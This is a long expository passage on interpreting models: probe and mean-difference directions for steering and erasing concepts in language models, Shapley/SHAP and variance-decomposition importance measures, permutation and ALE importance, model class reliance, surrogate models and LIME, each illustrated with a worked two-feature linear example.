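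In theory, the logistic weights and the covariance-corrected mean difference should point in the same direction, but their average cosine was only 0.30 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). A likely reason is that Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted the logistic probe to 5,000 examples in about 4,000 dimensions, which is far too little data to estimate a covariance matrix well.

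They then steered the model on four conflicts. Without steering, it followed the developer in 13.2 percent of its coherent responses. The covariance-corrected direction, the best separator on these conflicts, raised this only to 15.6 percent. The average of four logistic weight vectors, one trained on each conflict, raised it to 53.0 percent. At the same strength, none of the four did nearly as well alone. Averaging may have reduced the noise corrections specific to each conflict, though the experiment did not test this. The results show that logistic weights can steer the model, but not that they steer better than a pattern, because the experiment did not include steering with the plain mean difference.

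A pattern, such as the mean difference between two groups of activations, can also fail to steer a model as intended. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and people and about invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two groups perfectly. Yet adding the mean difference to the activations made the model refuse less often and fabricate more, the opposite of the intended effect. They suspect that this direction mostly captured differences in how the prompts were built.

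### Stability

Weight vectors also tend to vary more from sample to sample than mean differences do, as one would expect from the unstable weights in the superconductor regression. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) measured this for 150 probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had two language models solve problems step by step, then copied individual activations from each solution into a run where the same model had to answer immediately. The probes predicted whether the copied activation would produce the right answer.

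The activation pattern and the mean difference were almost identical, with a median cosine of 0.99, as expected from the algebra. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between these versions was 0.82 and 0.84 for the weights, and 0.99 for the mean differences.

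Training sets that share no data are a harder test. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares directions fitted to separate halves of the topics. In one model, agreement at the final token of English text was 0.86 for mean differences and 0.52 for probe weights. In Yoruba, agreement was 0.11 and −0.02, so neither method found a repeatable direction. The paper used a fixed penalty for the probes, and a different penalty might have made their weights more stable.

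### Erasing a concept

Researchers can also try to remove a concept from the activations and see what the language model does without it. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that giving all classes the same average activation is necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from achieving a lower expected loss than a constant guess. The theorem covers the usual convex losses, for which a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if every activation were replaced by its class average. If these averages are equal, the classifier would then receive the same input every time and could only make a constant guess.

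Removing the probe's weight vector from the activations doesn't meet this condition. In the two-feature example, removing the component along (3, −2) leaves class means that differ by (0.62, 0.92), and a new probe would still classify 66 percent of cases correctly. Removing the component along (1.4, 0.4) makes the means equal. LEACE, the method of Belrose and colleagues, uses both vectors. It uses the filter to estimate how much of the concept an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along the pattern, which changes the activations as little as possible.

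An older method removes the direction given by the probe's weights from the model's representations, trains a new probe and repeats. Belrose and colleagues used it to try to erase information about part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from BERT, an early language model. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common class. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions.

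The guarantee is about expected loss, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score may still rank the classes. Suppose every case in one class scores 0, while three quarters of the other class score 1 and the rest score −3. Both classes average 0, but the AUC is 0.75.

### Information that the model may not use

High probe accuracy shows that an activation contains information, but not that the language model uses it. In the BERT experiment, probes predicted part of speech most accurately from the earlier layers, but erasing it there barely affected the model's ability to predict missing words. Erasing it at layer 11 had the largest effect. A later layer might reconstruct the part of speech after an early erasure, so Belrose and colleagues then erased it at every layer of several newer models.

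In LLaMA 7B, this erasure raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no visible effect. This is good evidence that the model relies on the information. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because in three of the four Pythia models tested, the loss after erasure was higher than that of a predictor that uses only how common each token is. Losing grammatical categories alone should not do that much damage, so the erasure probably removed other useful information.

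### Correlated concepts

The mean difference contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts. Fel and colleagues equate it with a concept's direction only by assuming that the concept varies independently of everything else in the data. Plain statements about cities violate this assumption, because true ones also tend to be more probable as text (correlation 0.85). Among negated statements the correlation is −0.63, which is one reason to train on both kinds of statement.

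Marks and Tegmark tested the confusion between truth and probability by computing a mean difference from passages that stated nothing true or false, half ending in a likely token and half in an unlikely one. In the 13B model, this direction had an effect of 0.70 on false statements about Spanish words and 0.54 on true ones, larger than the effects of any logistic truth probe they tried on that model. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements. Probes trained on the same passages did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements were less probable than false ones. Successful steering on one dataset therefore does not establish which concept a direction represents.

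Comparisons with simpler predictors can expose some of these confusions. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that the type of conflict and the wording style alone predicted the winning side with 80 percent accuracy, so the mean difference's 81 percent is hardly evidence that it captures anything more. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested whether their probes detected only how far into the solution an activation occurred. They shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and retrained the probes. The average AUC for Llama fell from 0.84 to 0.55, so position explains little of the original performance.

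## How can credit be divided among correlated features?

Readers of a model often want one number for how much each feature matters. This is easy for a linear model with uncorrelated features, because the variance of the predictions is a sum with one term per feature: the squared coefficient times the feature's variance. In the two-feature example, f = 3x₁ − 2x₂, the terms would be 9 and 4. But x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.8, so their contributions partly cancel, and the variance is only

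9 + 4 − 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.8 = 3.4

The last term, −9.6, comes from both features together, and any division of the 3.4 needs a rule for splitting it.

### The Shapley value

The most popular rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members in 1953. Suppose that Ana would earn $60 working alone, Ben would earn $20, and together they would earn $100. If Ana starts and Ben joins her, she adds $60 and he adds $40. If Ben starts, he adds $20 and she adds $80. The Shapley value averages what each person adds over the two orders, which gives Ana $70 and Ben $30.

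With q members, the formula for member j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (q − |S| − 1)! / q!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is what the group S earns alone, and the sum runs over every group that excludes j. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before j.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists the axioms behind the Shapley value. Members who always add the same amount get the same share, and a member who never adds anything gets nothing. Under the third axiom, additivity, if two games are added together, each member's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games. The Shapley value is the only division of the full total that satisfies all three. Kumar and colleagues cite a game theory textbook that calls the additivity axiom "not nearly so innocent as the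 other two".

These axioms apply once somebody has chosen v. For a statistical model there are several reasonable choices, and most of the disagreement is about which to use.

### Dividing a single prediction

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies the Shapley value to one prediction at a time. The features are the members, and the total to be divided is the prediction for one case minus the average prediction. The value of a group of features is the average prediction when only those features are known.

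To calculate that average, the analyst has to fill in values for the unknown features. Interventional SHAP draws these values from the data without regard to the known features, as partial dependence does. Conditional SHAP draws them from cases that share the known values. The table shows both calculations for a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, where the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.

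| Step | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction if only x₁ is known | 3 | 3 − 2 × 0.8 = 1.4 |
| Average prediction if only x₂ is known | −2 | 3 × 0.8 − 2 = 0.4 |
| Prediction if both are known | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ comes first: x₁ adds, then x₂ adds | 3, then −2 | 1.4, then −0.4 |
| x₂ comes first: x₂ adds, then x₁ adds | −2, then 3 | 0.4, then 0.6 |
| SHAP value of x₁ | 3 | (1.4 + 0.6)/2 = 1 |
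| SHAP value of x₂ | −2 | (−0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0 |

In the interventional column, the order makes no difference. This is true of every linear model, and the result is

φⱼ = bⱼ × (xⱼ − mean of xⱼ)

Interventional SHAP therefore restates the coefficient. For the mortgage client from the first section, it produces the same list of terms, measured relative to the average applicant.

Each feature's conditional value depends on both features. In the example, the conditional value of x₂ is 0.8(x₁ − x₂), which is zero in the table only because x₁ and x₂ are equal there. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the values are 2.2 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂, even though x₂ is exactly average. Someone who knows only that x₁ is 1 would expect x₂ to be 0.8, so learning that it is 0 raises the expected prediction from 1.4 to 3.

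The simple formula does not hold with a nonlinear link, even for interventional SHAP. Suppose again that 3x₁ − 2x₂ is the log-odds of an outcome. For the case in the table, the SHAP values are still 3 and −2 in log-odds, but in probability they are about +41 and −18 percentage points. These add up to the difference between the prediction of 0.73 and the average of 0.50.

### Which version is right?

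The main complaint about conditional SHAP is that it can credit a feature the model does not use. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to data on 25,535 Americans, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no importance, but conditional SHAP gave it some, because it is correlated with features in the model. Chen and colleagues say this could help detect indirect discrimination, though they add that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find features that stand in for a protected characteristic.

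Conditional values also depend on which features the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding an exact copy of one feature. If the two-feature example had a third feature identical to x₂, the conditional values for the case in the table would change from 1 and 0 to 0.87 for x₁ and 0.07 each for x₂ and its copy, although no prediction would change. Two auditors of the same model could report different numbers because only one of them included the copy.

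The objection to interventional SHAP is that it extrapolates. For example, if a model includes x₁, x₂ and their product as features, the method pairs values of x₁ and x₂ with products they cannot have. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the statisticians Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional SHAP for risk management for this reason. The same paper concludes that interventional SHAP describes the function, while conditional SHAP describes the data.

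Chen and colleagues support the same distinction with two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and reset the features to their averages one at a time, in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This confirms that interventional values suit the applicant's question, but the result was nearly guaranteed, because resetting a feature to its average changes a linear score by exactly bⱼ(xⱼ − mean), the interventional value.

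In a second, fairer experiment, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional SHAP. But an elastic net, whose penalty spreads weight across correlated genes, did about as well with interventional SHAP as the lasso did with conditional SHAP. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. For a linear model, changing the penalty can be a faster way to share credit among correlated features than changing the explanation method.

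Kumar and colleagues are more pessimistic and call the choice a catch-22. They also raise objections that apply to both versions. In a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, someone with x = 1 has the highest possible prediction, 2, and a SHAP value of +2. That person might conclude that raising x would help, but it would lower the prediction. For a product of independent features with mean zero, SHAP always divides the prediction equally among them, even if only one has an extreme value.

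### Bringing in causes

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replaces the choice between the two versions with a causal question. To find the value of a group of features, the analyst imagines setting those features and lets the others respond as a causal model predicts. For the case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, this gives four possible answers:

| Causal relation between the features | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
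|---|---|---|
| A common cause affects both | 3 | −2 |
| x₁ affects x₂ | 2.2 | −1.2 |
| x₂ affects x₁ | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| Each affects the other | 1 | 0 |

Each row adds up to the prediction of 1. The first row matches interventional SHAP and the last matches conditional SHAP, so both are special cases. As with total dependence plots, the data are rarely enough to determine which row applies.

Sometimes the relation between two features is known because one determines the other, as a full postcode determines a city. *RelShap* (2026) works out the linear case. If x₁ determines x₂ but x₂ does not determine x₁, half of the credit that interventional SHAP gives x₂ moves to x₁.

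Most users get the interventional version without choosing it. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that it is the default in recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used software for tree models. Packages for the conditional version exist, but according to the same paper, two leading ones do not provide confidence intervals of established accuracy for their importance estimates. Anyone who publishes SHAP values for correlated features should name the version used, because the example shows that the choice can change a value from −2 to 0.

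### Dividing the explained variance

Statisticians were using Shapley's rule for regression long before SHAP, to divide a whole model's R² instead of a single prediction. Here the value of a group of features is the variance that a regression on those features alone explains. In the two-feature example, x₁ alone explains 1.4² = 1.96 of the variance of f, x₂ alone explains 0.4² = 0.16, and together they explain all 3.4. Averaging over the two orders gives

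x₁: (1.96 + 3.24)/2 = 2.60

x₂: (0.16 + 1.44)/2 = 0.80

or 76 and 24 percent of the total.

This division is called LMG, after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who published it in 1980. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban, 2026) describes how researchers in different fields rediscovered it under names such as hierarchical partitioning and dominance analysis. It attracted little attention at first, probably because it needs a regression for every subset of the features, or 1,024 regressions for ten features.

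LMG is the recommended measure in *Relative Importance of Regressors in Linear Models* (Groemping, 2023), a standard R package. According to the manual, the package's bootstrap confidence intervals can miss the true value up to twice as often as they should, and should be used only for exploration.

For logistic regression, the analyst needs a substitute for R². Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a measure that never falls when a feature is added, equals 0 for a model without features and equals 1 for a perfect fit. The log-likelihood fails the second condition, so the shares do not add up to it. Their preferred measure works for the whole family of generalised linear models. For logistic regression it is

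1 − (log-likelihood of the model / log-likelihood without any features)

which is also known as McFadden's R².

Like conditional SHAP, LMG can give credit to a feature that has almost no role in the formula. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) gives the example y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, where x₂ is independent of the other two features and x₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. LMG assigns x₃ 20 percent of the credit because x₃ on its own predicts y almost as well as x₁ does.

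*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) gives an extreme example in which f = 1,000,000x₁ + x₂ and x₁ is always exactly a million times x₂. The two features have equal Shapley shares despite their different coefficients. Owen and Prieur find this reasonable because either feature alone is enough to calculate f.

*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) takes the opposite view, arguing that no method should be able to estimate the importance of one feature in a perfectly correlated set, and that an infinitely wide confidence interval would be the appropriate answer. If the outcome depends on one of ten identical features, LMG instead gives each a tenth of the explained variance, and adding more copies shrinks each share. The paper's argument is convincing if the question is which feature matters in the formula, since the data can't show which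 of the identical features it is. Owen and Prieur's answer suits someone who wants to know which features carry the information.

Other rules divide the variance in proportion to what each feature adds when the others are already in the model. With y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, such a rule cuts the share of x₃ from 20 percent to 0.00005 percent. In the two-feature example, it gives 2.35 and 1.05 instead of 2.60 and 0.80. Groemping's manual also recommends PMVD, a version for linear regression, but the package offers it only to users outside the United States because of a possible conflict with an American patent.

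### Unique and shared parts

Commonality analysis does not force the shared part onto individual features. It reports what each feature explains uniquely and what the features explain in common. The unique part is the loss of explained variance when the analyst removes the feature and refits the model:

Unique to x₁: 3.4 − 0.16 = 3.24

Unique to x₂: 3.4 − 1.96 = 1.44

Shared: 3.4 − 3.24 − 1.44 = −1.28

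With two features, each feature's LMG share is its unique part plus half of the shared part, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) points out. Here the shares are 3.24 − 0.64 = 2.60 and 1.44 − 0.64 = 0.80.

The shared part can be negative, unlike a variance, because it is a difference between variances. It equals the variance that the features explain separately, 1.96 + 0.16 = 2.12, minus the 3.4 that they explain together, which gives −1.28. It is positive when the features partly duplicate each other and negative when they explain more together than the sum of what each explains alone.

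Rewriting the formula shows why this happens:

f = 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 2.5(x₁ − x₂)

The difference x₁ − x₂ has a variance of only 0.4, compared with 3.6 for the sum, but accounts for 2.5 of the 3.4 units of variance in f. Each feature's correlation with the difference is only 0.32 in absolute value, so both features are needed to measure the difference well. If the formula were 3x₁ + 2x₂, the unique parts would still be 3.24 and 1.44, but the shared part would be +17.92 of a total 22.6.

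*Multiple Linear Regression and Correlation* (2021) notes that some researchers call the negative case "enhancement" and others call it "suppression". Both names fit, because suppressing noise in one feature enhances its predictive power. The paper also repeats a warning against the common practice of discarding the directions in which the features vary least. In the example, discarding x₁ − x₂ would lose 74 percent of the variance of f.

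Published analyses contain both signs. In *The edge orientation entropy of natural scenes*, researchers predicted how long infants looked at images. One predictor was adults' ratings of how pleasant the images were, and the other was a measure of how varied the directions of their edges were. The ratings uniquely explained 12.2 percent of the variance and the edges 14.2 percent, while 49.2 percent was shared. Most of what the model explains therefore cannot be assigned to either predictor without an extra rule such as LMG. (The three parts add up to the ordinary R², about 75.6 percent. The paper's stated total of 73.4 percent is the adjusted R².)

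*Intelligence and Sensory Sensitivity as Predictors of Emotion Recognition Ability* used commonality analysis to split a regression's R² of 0.17 into parts. The regression used intelligence, visual sensitivity and gender to predict how well people recognised emotions. Every shared part that involved gender was negative, which the researchers took as a sign that gender was a suppressor. Three features produce seven parts and ten would produce 1,023, so a full commonality analysis soon becomes harder to read than the regression.

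### Shuffling a feature

Permutation importance measures how much a model's predictions depend on a feature, without refitting the model. Breiman introduced it for random forests in 2001. The analyst measures the model's error, shuffles one feature's column so that each row gets another row's value at random, and measures the error again. The increase in error is the feature's importance.

In the two-feature example, shuffling replaces x₁ with an unrelated value x₁′ and changes the prediction by 3(x₁′ − x₁). The average square of this change is 9 × 2 = 18, so the squared error rises by 18. Shuffling x₂ raises it by 4 × 2 = 8.

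Both numbers are larger than 3.4, the variance of the predictions. If the analyst always predicted the average instead of using the model, the squared error would rise by only 3.4. Shuffling raises it more because it creates implausible rows. A typical row with x₁ = 2 has x₂ = 1.6 and a prediction of 2.8. After shuffling, the same row might have x₂ = −2 and a prediction of 10. Permutation importance therefore does not measure how much accuracy a feature contributes, although people often read it that way.

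Conditional permutation avoids most implausible rows by shuffling a feature only among rows with similar values of the other features. For a linear model with two correlated features of variance 1, Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, give the resulting importance as 2b²(1 − r²), where b is the feature's coefficient and r is the correlation. Ordinary shuffling gives 2b². In the example, the conditional importances are 6.48 and 2.88, exactly twice the unique parts from commonality analysis. Removing a feature and refitting the model would give the unique parts directly.

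Zhu and Apley object that conditional permutation underestimates the importance of correlated features. If the correlation in the example were 0.99, x₁ would score only 0.36 despite its coefficient of 3. An independent third feature with a coefficient of 0.5 would score 0.50 and rank above it. This ranking would mislead someone who wants to know how strongly the model responds to x₁, but it would be right for a hospital deciding which test to stop paying for, because x₂ could replace nearly all the information in x₁.

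### Importance from accumulated local effects

Zhu and Apley propose a measure that uses only small changes around real cases, as ALE curves do. Its simplest form is the variance of a feature's ALE curve over the data. For a linear model, this is b² times the feature's variance, which gives 9 and 4 in the example.

The ALE curve averages out interactions, so Zhu and Apley add a second measure that includes them:

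1. Calculate how much each row's prediction changes across its interval, as for an ALE curve.
2. Instead of averaging these changes, join one change from each interval into a path. One method joins the smallest changes with each other, then the second smallest, and so on.
3. Add up the changes along each path, which gives one curve per path.
4. Calculate the variance of the curves' heights over all the paths and all the feature's values in the data.

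Without interactions, all the curves are the same and the two measures are equal. For the earlier model x₁x₂, with a correlation of 0.8, the first measure is 0.32 and the second is 0.68, and the difference indicates an interaction. Joining changes by size can exaggerate interactions when the fitted model is jagged, as sums of trees often are. A second method reduces this problem by joining rows with similar values of the other features.

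Zhu and Apley tested the measures on the same kind of data as Apley's earlier simulation, where the outcome is x₁ + x₂² plus noise and the two features are nearly equal. They drew 100 samples of 200 cases and fitted a neural network to each. The table shows the square roots of the importance scores. On this scale, the true function gives 0.29 for x₁ and 0.30 for x₂. Permutation importance is larger by a factor of √2, so the true function gives about 0.41 and 0.43 for that measure.

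| Measure | x₁: mean (standard deviation) | x₂: mean (standard deviation) | Most unequal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-based, first measure | 0.29 (0.04) | 0.31 (0.03) | 0.20 and 0.38 |
| Interventional SHAP | 0.30 (0.07) | 0.33 (0.13) | 0.69 and 0.005 |
| Permutation | 0.47 (0.13) | 0.51 (0.19) | 0.20 and 0.93 |

All three are reasonable on average, but an analyst has only one sample. In one of the 100 repetitions, SHAP showed x₂ as almost irrelevant. The likely cause is extrapolation, as in the earlier simulation.

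The experiment is good evidence for using ALE-based scores in place of shuffling or interventional SHAP when a flexible model has correlated features. It did not test conditional methods, which Zhu and Apley left out because they consider them unsuitable as importance measures. They also reject the requirement that scores add up to the variance of the predictions. If two features have coefficients of 1 and a correlation of −0.9, LMG gives each only 0.1, although the model responds strongly to both. For a linear model, the ALE-based score is the square of the standardised coefficient, so it adds no information to the wage table in the first section.

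### Eight scores for one model

The scores for the two-feature example are below. For SHAP, they are the average squared values over the population.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained alone | 1.96 | 0.16 | 12.25 |
| Conditional SHAP | 2.06 | 0.26 | 8.0 |
| LMG | 2.60 | 0.80 | 3.25 |
| Unique variance | 3.24 | 1.44 | 2.25 |
| Conditional permutation | 6.48 | 2.88 | 2.25 |
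| Interventional SHAP | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| ALE-based | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| Permutation | 18 | 8 | 2.25 |

Only the LMG scores add up to 3.4. All eight measures rank x₁ first, and five score it 2.25 times as high as x₂, which is the squared ratio of the coefficients. Those five ratios match only because there are two features with equal variances, so the correlation reduces both unique parts by the same proportion. With a third, uncorrelated feature, the rankings can differ, as they do in the example with a correlation of 0.99.

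*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses similar definitions but applies them to the best possible predictor for each group of features instead of to one fitted model. This matters because a fitted model is usually one of many that predict about equally well.

### Equally accurate models

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose reporting a range of importance, called model class reliance, instead of a single score. The analyst chooses a class of models, such as all linear regressions on certain features, and a small loss of accuracy to tolerate. The range runs from a feature's lowest to its highest permutation importance among the models within that tolerance.

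Suppose the outcome in the two-feature example is f plus independent noise with a variance of 3.4. The best model then has a squared error of 3.4. If the analyst accepts any linear model with an error of up to 3.5, the first and last models below are, to the precision shown, the two extremes. (Fisher and colleagues usually divide the error after shuffling by the original error. The table uses the difference, as above.)

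| Model | Squared error | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ | 3.5 | 13.0 | 4.8 |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 3.4 | 18.0 | 8.0 |
| 3.5x₁ − 2.5x₂ | 3.5 | 23.8 | 12.0 |

A 3 percent increase in error allows the importance of x₂ to vary by a factor of 2.5. The two ranges do not overlap, so every model within the tolerance relies more on x₁ than on x₂. If the correlation were 0.99, dropping x₂ and refitting would raise the error by only 0.08, so the models within the tolerance would include one that ignores x₂.

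This uncertainty comes from the choice among good models, not from sampling error, so it remains even when the analyst knows the whole population, as in this example. The lasso and the elastic net in the gene experiment illustrate the same choice.

Fisher and colleagues also use the range to study models they cannot inspect. They used the Broward County records to examine how much a proprietary model of re-offending, such as COMPAS, might rely on race and sex. If the hidden model predicts well and behaves like some member of the chosen class, its reliance must lie within the range. Both conditions are hard to confirm without access to the model, and a class that is too narrow could exclude the model being studied.

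## When can a smaller model stand in for the fitted one?

A model of a simple type can still be too large to read. The superconductor regression has 81 coefficients, and one decision tree in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) has 9,969 nodes. An analyst may also combine several small models by voting, which leaves no single list of coefficients to read.

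One remedy is a surrogate, a smaller model trained to reproduce the predictions of the large one. (Engineers often use the word differently. As Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, they mean a fast emulator of a slow computer simulation, which need not be readable.)

### The choice of inputs

Building a surrogate takes four steps:

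1. Choose a set of inputs, such as the training data or newly generated points.
2. Record the model's prediction for each input.
3. Fit a smaller model to those predictions, ignoring the real outcomes.
4. Measure fidelity, which is how closely the two models' predictions match, on inputs left out of the fit.

For numerical predictions, the usual measure of fidelity is R², the share of the variance in the fitted model's predictions that the surrogate reproduces. For decisions, the measure can be the share of cases in which the two models agree.

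The first step in building a surrogate is choosing the data to fit it to, which is easy to overlook but can determine the result. Suppose we want a surrogate for the two-feature example, f = 3x₁ − 2x₂, that uses only x₁. We could fit it to the real data, where the features have a correlation of 0.8, or to new points with each feature sampled independently.

| Inputs used for fitting | Best surrogate | R² on those inputs | R² on the real data |
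|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 1.4x₁ | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Independent samples | 3x₁ | 0.69 | −0.18 |

The first slope matches the marginal plot, and the second is the coefficient. The second surrogate has higher fidelity on its own inputs, but its R² on the real data is negative, so it does worse there than always predicting the average. Reporting "fidelity 0.69" would therefore be accurate but would badly mislead anyone who wanted a stand-in for real cases. The choice of input data matters even more for a surrogate that uses only x₂, because changing the data reverses the sign of the slope.

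### Replacing the whole model

A global surrogate approximates a model over its whole range of inputs. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1996) presented TREPAN, an influential early method that grows a decision tree from a trained neural network's outputs. Since the network can label any input, the tree can draw on more than the original training cases. They report that their trees were accurate, comprehensible and highly faithful to the networks.

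Thirty years later, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started from a model that was already transparent. It predicts loan defaults and fraud from a single product:

score = α × x₁^β₁ × x₂^β₂ × … × x_q^β_q

A logistic curve converts the score to a probability. The logarithm of the score's absolute value is a sum of the features' logarithms weighted by their exponents, so the exponents work much like a linear model's coefficients. For one set of loans, the equation has 42 features, so few people could follow it even though every part is visible.

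Lumadjeng and colleagues simplified each fitted equation in four ways:

- The pruned equation keeps only the features with the largest exponents. They kept as few as possible while staying within 0.01 of the full equation's performance on validation data.
- The directional rule also replaces each remaining exponent with +1 or −1.
- The scorecard turns each remaining feature into a yes-or-no condition, such as "income is above the median", worth one to five points according to its exponent.
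- The tally counts how many of those conditions hold.

For example, exponents of 1.4, −0.9 and −0.4 become 5, 3 and 1 points on the scorecard. An applicant who meets only the first two conditions gets 8 points on the scorecard and 2 on the tally.

They tested these versions on four public datasets of 30,000 to 395,492 records. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a score picks out the rare cases. The area is 1 for a perfect score and roughly the share of rare cases in the data for a random one. The numbers in parentheses are rank correlations with the full equation, where 1 means both put the cases in the same order.

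| Dataset (share of rare cases) | Full | Pruned | Directional | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default (10.1%) | 0.886 | 0.885 (0.85) | 0.642 (0.57) | 0.329 (0.21) | 0.300 (0.20) |
| Account fraud (9.4%) | 0.647 | 0.647 (0.85) | 0.639 (0.83) | 0.333 (0.67) | 0.291 (0.66) |
| Credit default (22.1%) | 0.380 | 0.377 (0.82) | 0.381 (0.74) | 0.303 (0.38) | 0.334 (0.53) |
| Card fraud (0.17%) | 0.677 | 0.675 (0.70) | 0.621 (0.61) | 0.018 (0.26) | 0.017 (0.41) |

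Pruning barely reduced performance, even though it cut the loan equation from 42 features to six or seven. The scorecards and tallies did much worse, partly because Lumadjeng and colleagues deliberately used fixed cut-offs, usually the median. A condition that half of all transactions meet is a crude way to find the 0.17 percent that are fraudulent. Scorecards with better cut-offs, or ones trained directly on the outcomes, might lose much less performance.

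Replacing a larger model with a smaller one requires accuracy on real outcomes, but using the smaller model to explain the larger one requires fidelity to the larger model's outputs. In the credit-default row, the directional rule predicts defaults as well as the full equation, so a lender could use it instead. But it ranks applicants differently, so it would be an unreliable guide to decisions the lender had already made with the full equation.

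Lumadjeng and colleagues also give a formula for predicting the fidelity of the directional rule before anyone tests it. For a linear score with coefficients b, signs d and feature covariance matrix Σ, the correlation between the original score and the sign-only score is

ρ = bᵀΣd / √(bᵀΣb × dᵀΣd)

If the features are jointly normal, the rank correlation between the fitted score and the sign-only score is (2/π) arcsin ρ, where ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two scores. In the two-feature example, the sign-only score is x₁ − x₂. When the features have a correlation of 0.8, ρ is 0.86 and the rank correlation is 0.66, so the two scores put about 83 percent of pairs of cases in the same order. If the features were uncorrelated, the scores would agree on 94 percent of pairs. In this example, collinearity therefore makes it riskier to ignore the sizes of the coefficients.

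On three of the datasets, the predicted rank correlations differed from the observed ones by 0.017 on average. The average error on account fraud was larger, at 0.236, because the main features there are small counts that produce many tied scores.

### LIME

A surrogate that is poor overall may still be good near one case. This is the idea behind LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyse the default version for tables of numerical data:

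1. Divide each feature's range into four bins, with a quarter of the training data in each.
2. Generate new points, 5,000 by default. For each feature, pick one of the four bins at random, then draw a value within it from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges.
3. Record the model's prediction for each point.
4. Replace each feature's value with 1 if it is in the same bin as the case being explained, and 0 if not.
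5. Give each point a weight that falls with the number of features in a different bin. A setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly it falls.
6. Fit a weighted linear regression of the predictions on the zeros and ones, and report its largest coefficients.

Because step 2 samples the features independently, LIME extrapolates when they are correlated, as partial dependence does.

When the model itself is linear, one might expect LIME to return its coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, with enough samples, it returns each coefficient multiplied by a factor that depends on the case's bin:

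LIME coefficient = bⱼ × (mean of xⱼ in the case's bin − average of its means in the other bins)

A feature with a coefficient of zero therefore correctly gets zero. For any other feature, the answer depends on where the case lies. If the features in the two-feature example are normally distributed, LIME gives x₂ these values, although its coefficient is always −2:

| Value of x₂ | Below −0.67 | −0.67 to 0 | 0 to 0.67 | Above 0.67 |
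|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME coefficient | +3.7 | +0.9 | −0.9 | −3.7 |

A positive value means that being in this bin raises the prediction compared with being in the other three. Someone who read it as the effect of increasing x₂ would get the direction wrong for half of all cases. The explanation also jumps at the edges of the bins, so it changes fourfold when x₂ moves from 0.66 to 0.68 but stays the same from 0.68 to 3.

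LIME gives the same explanation for all cases that share the same bins. The original model predicts 4 for x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and −1 for x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, but LIME's surrogate predicts about 1.4 for both. The surrogate is therefore inaccurate at the case it is supposed to explain, even though the original model is linear.

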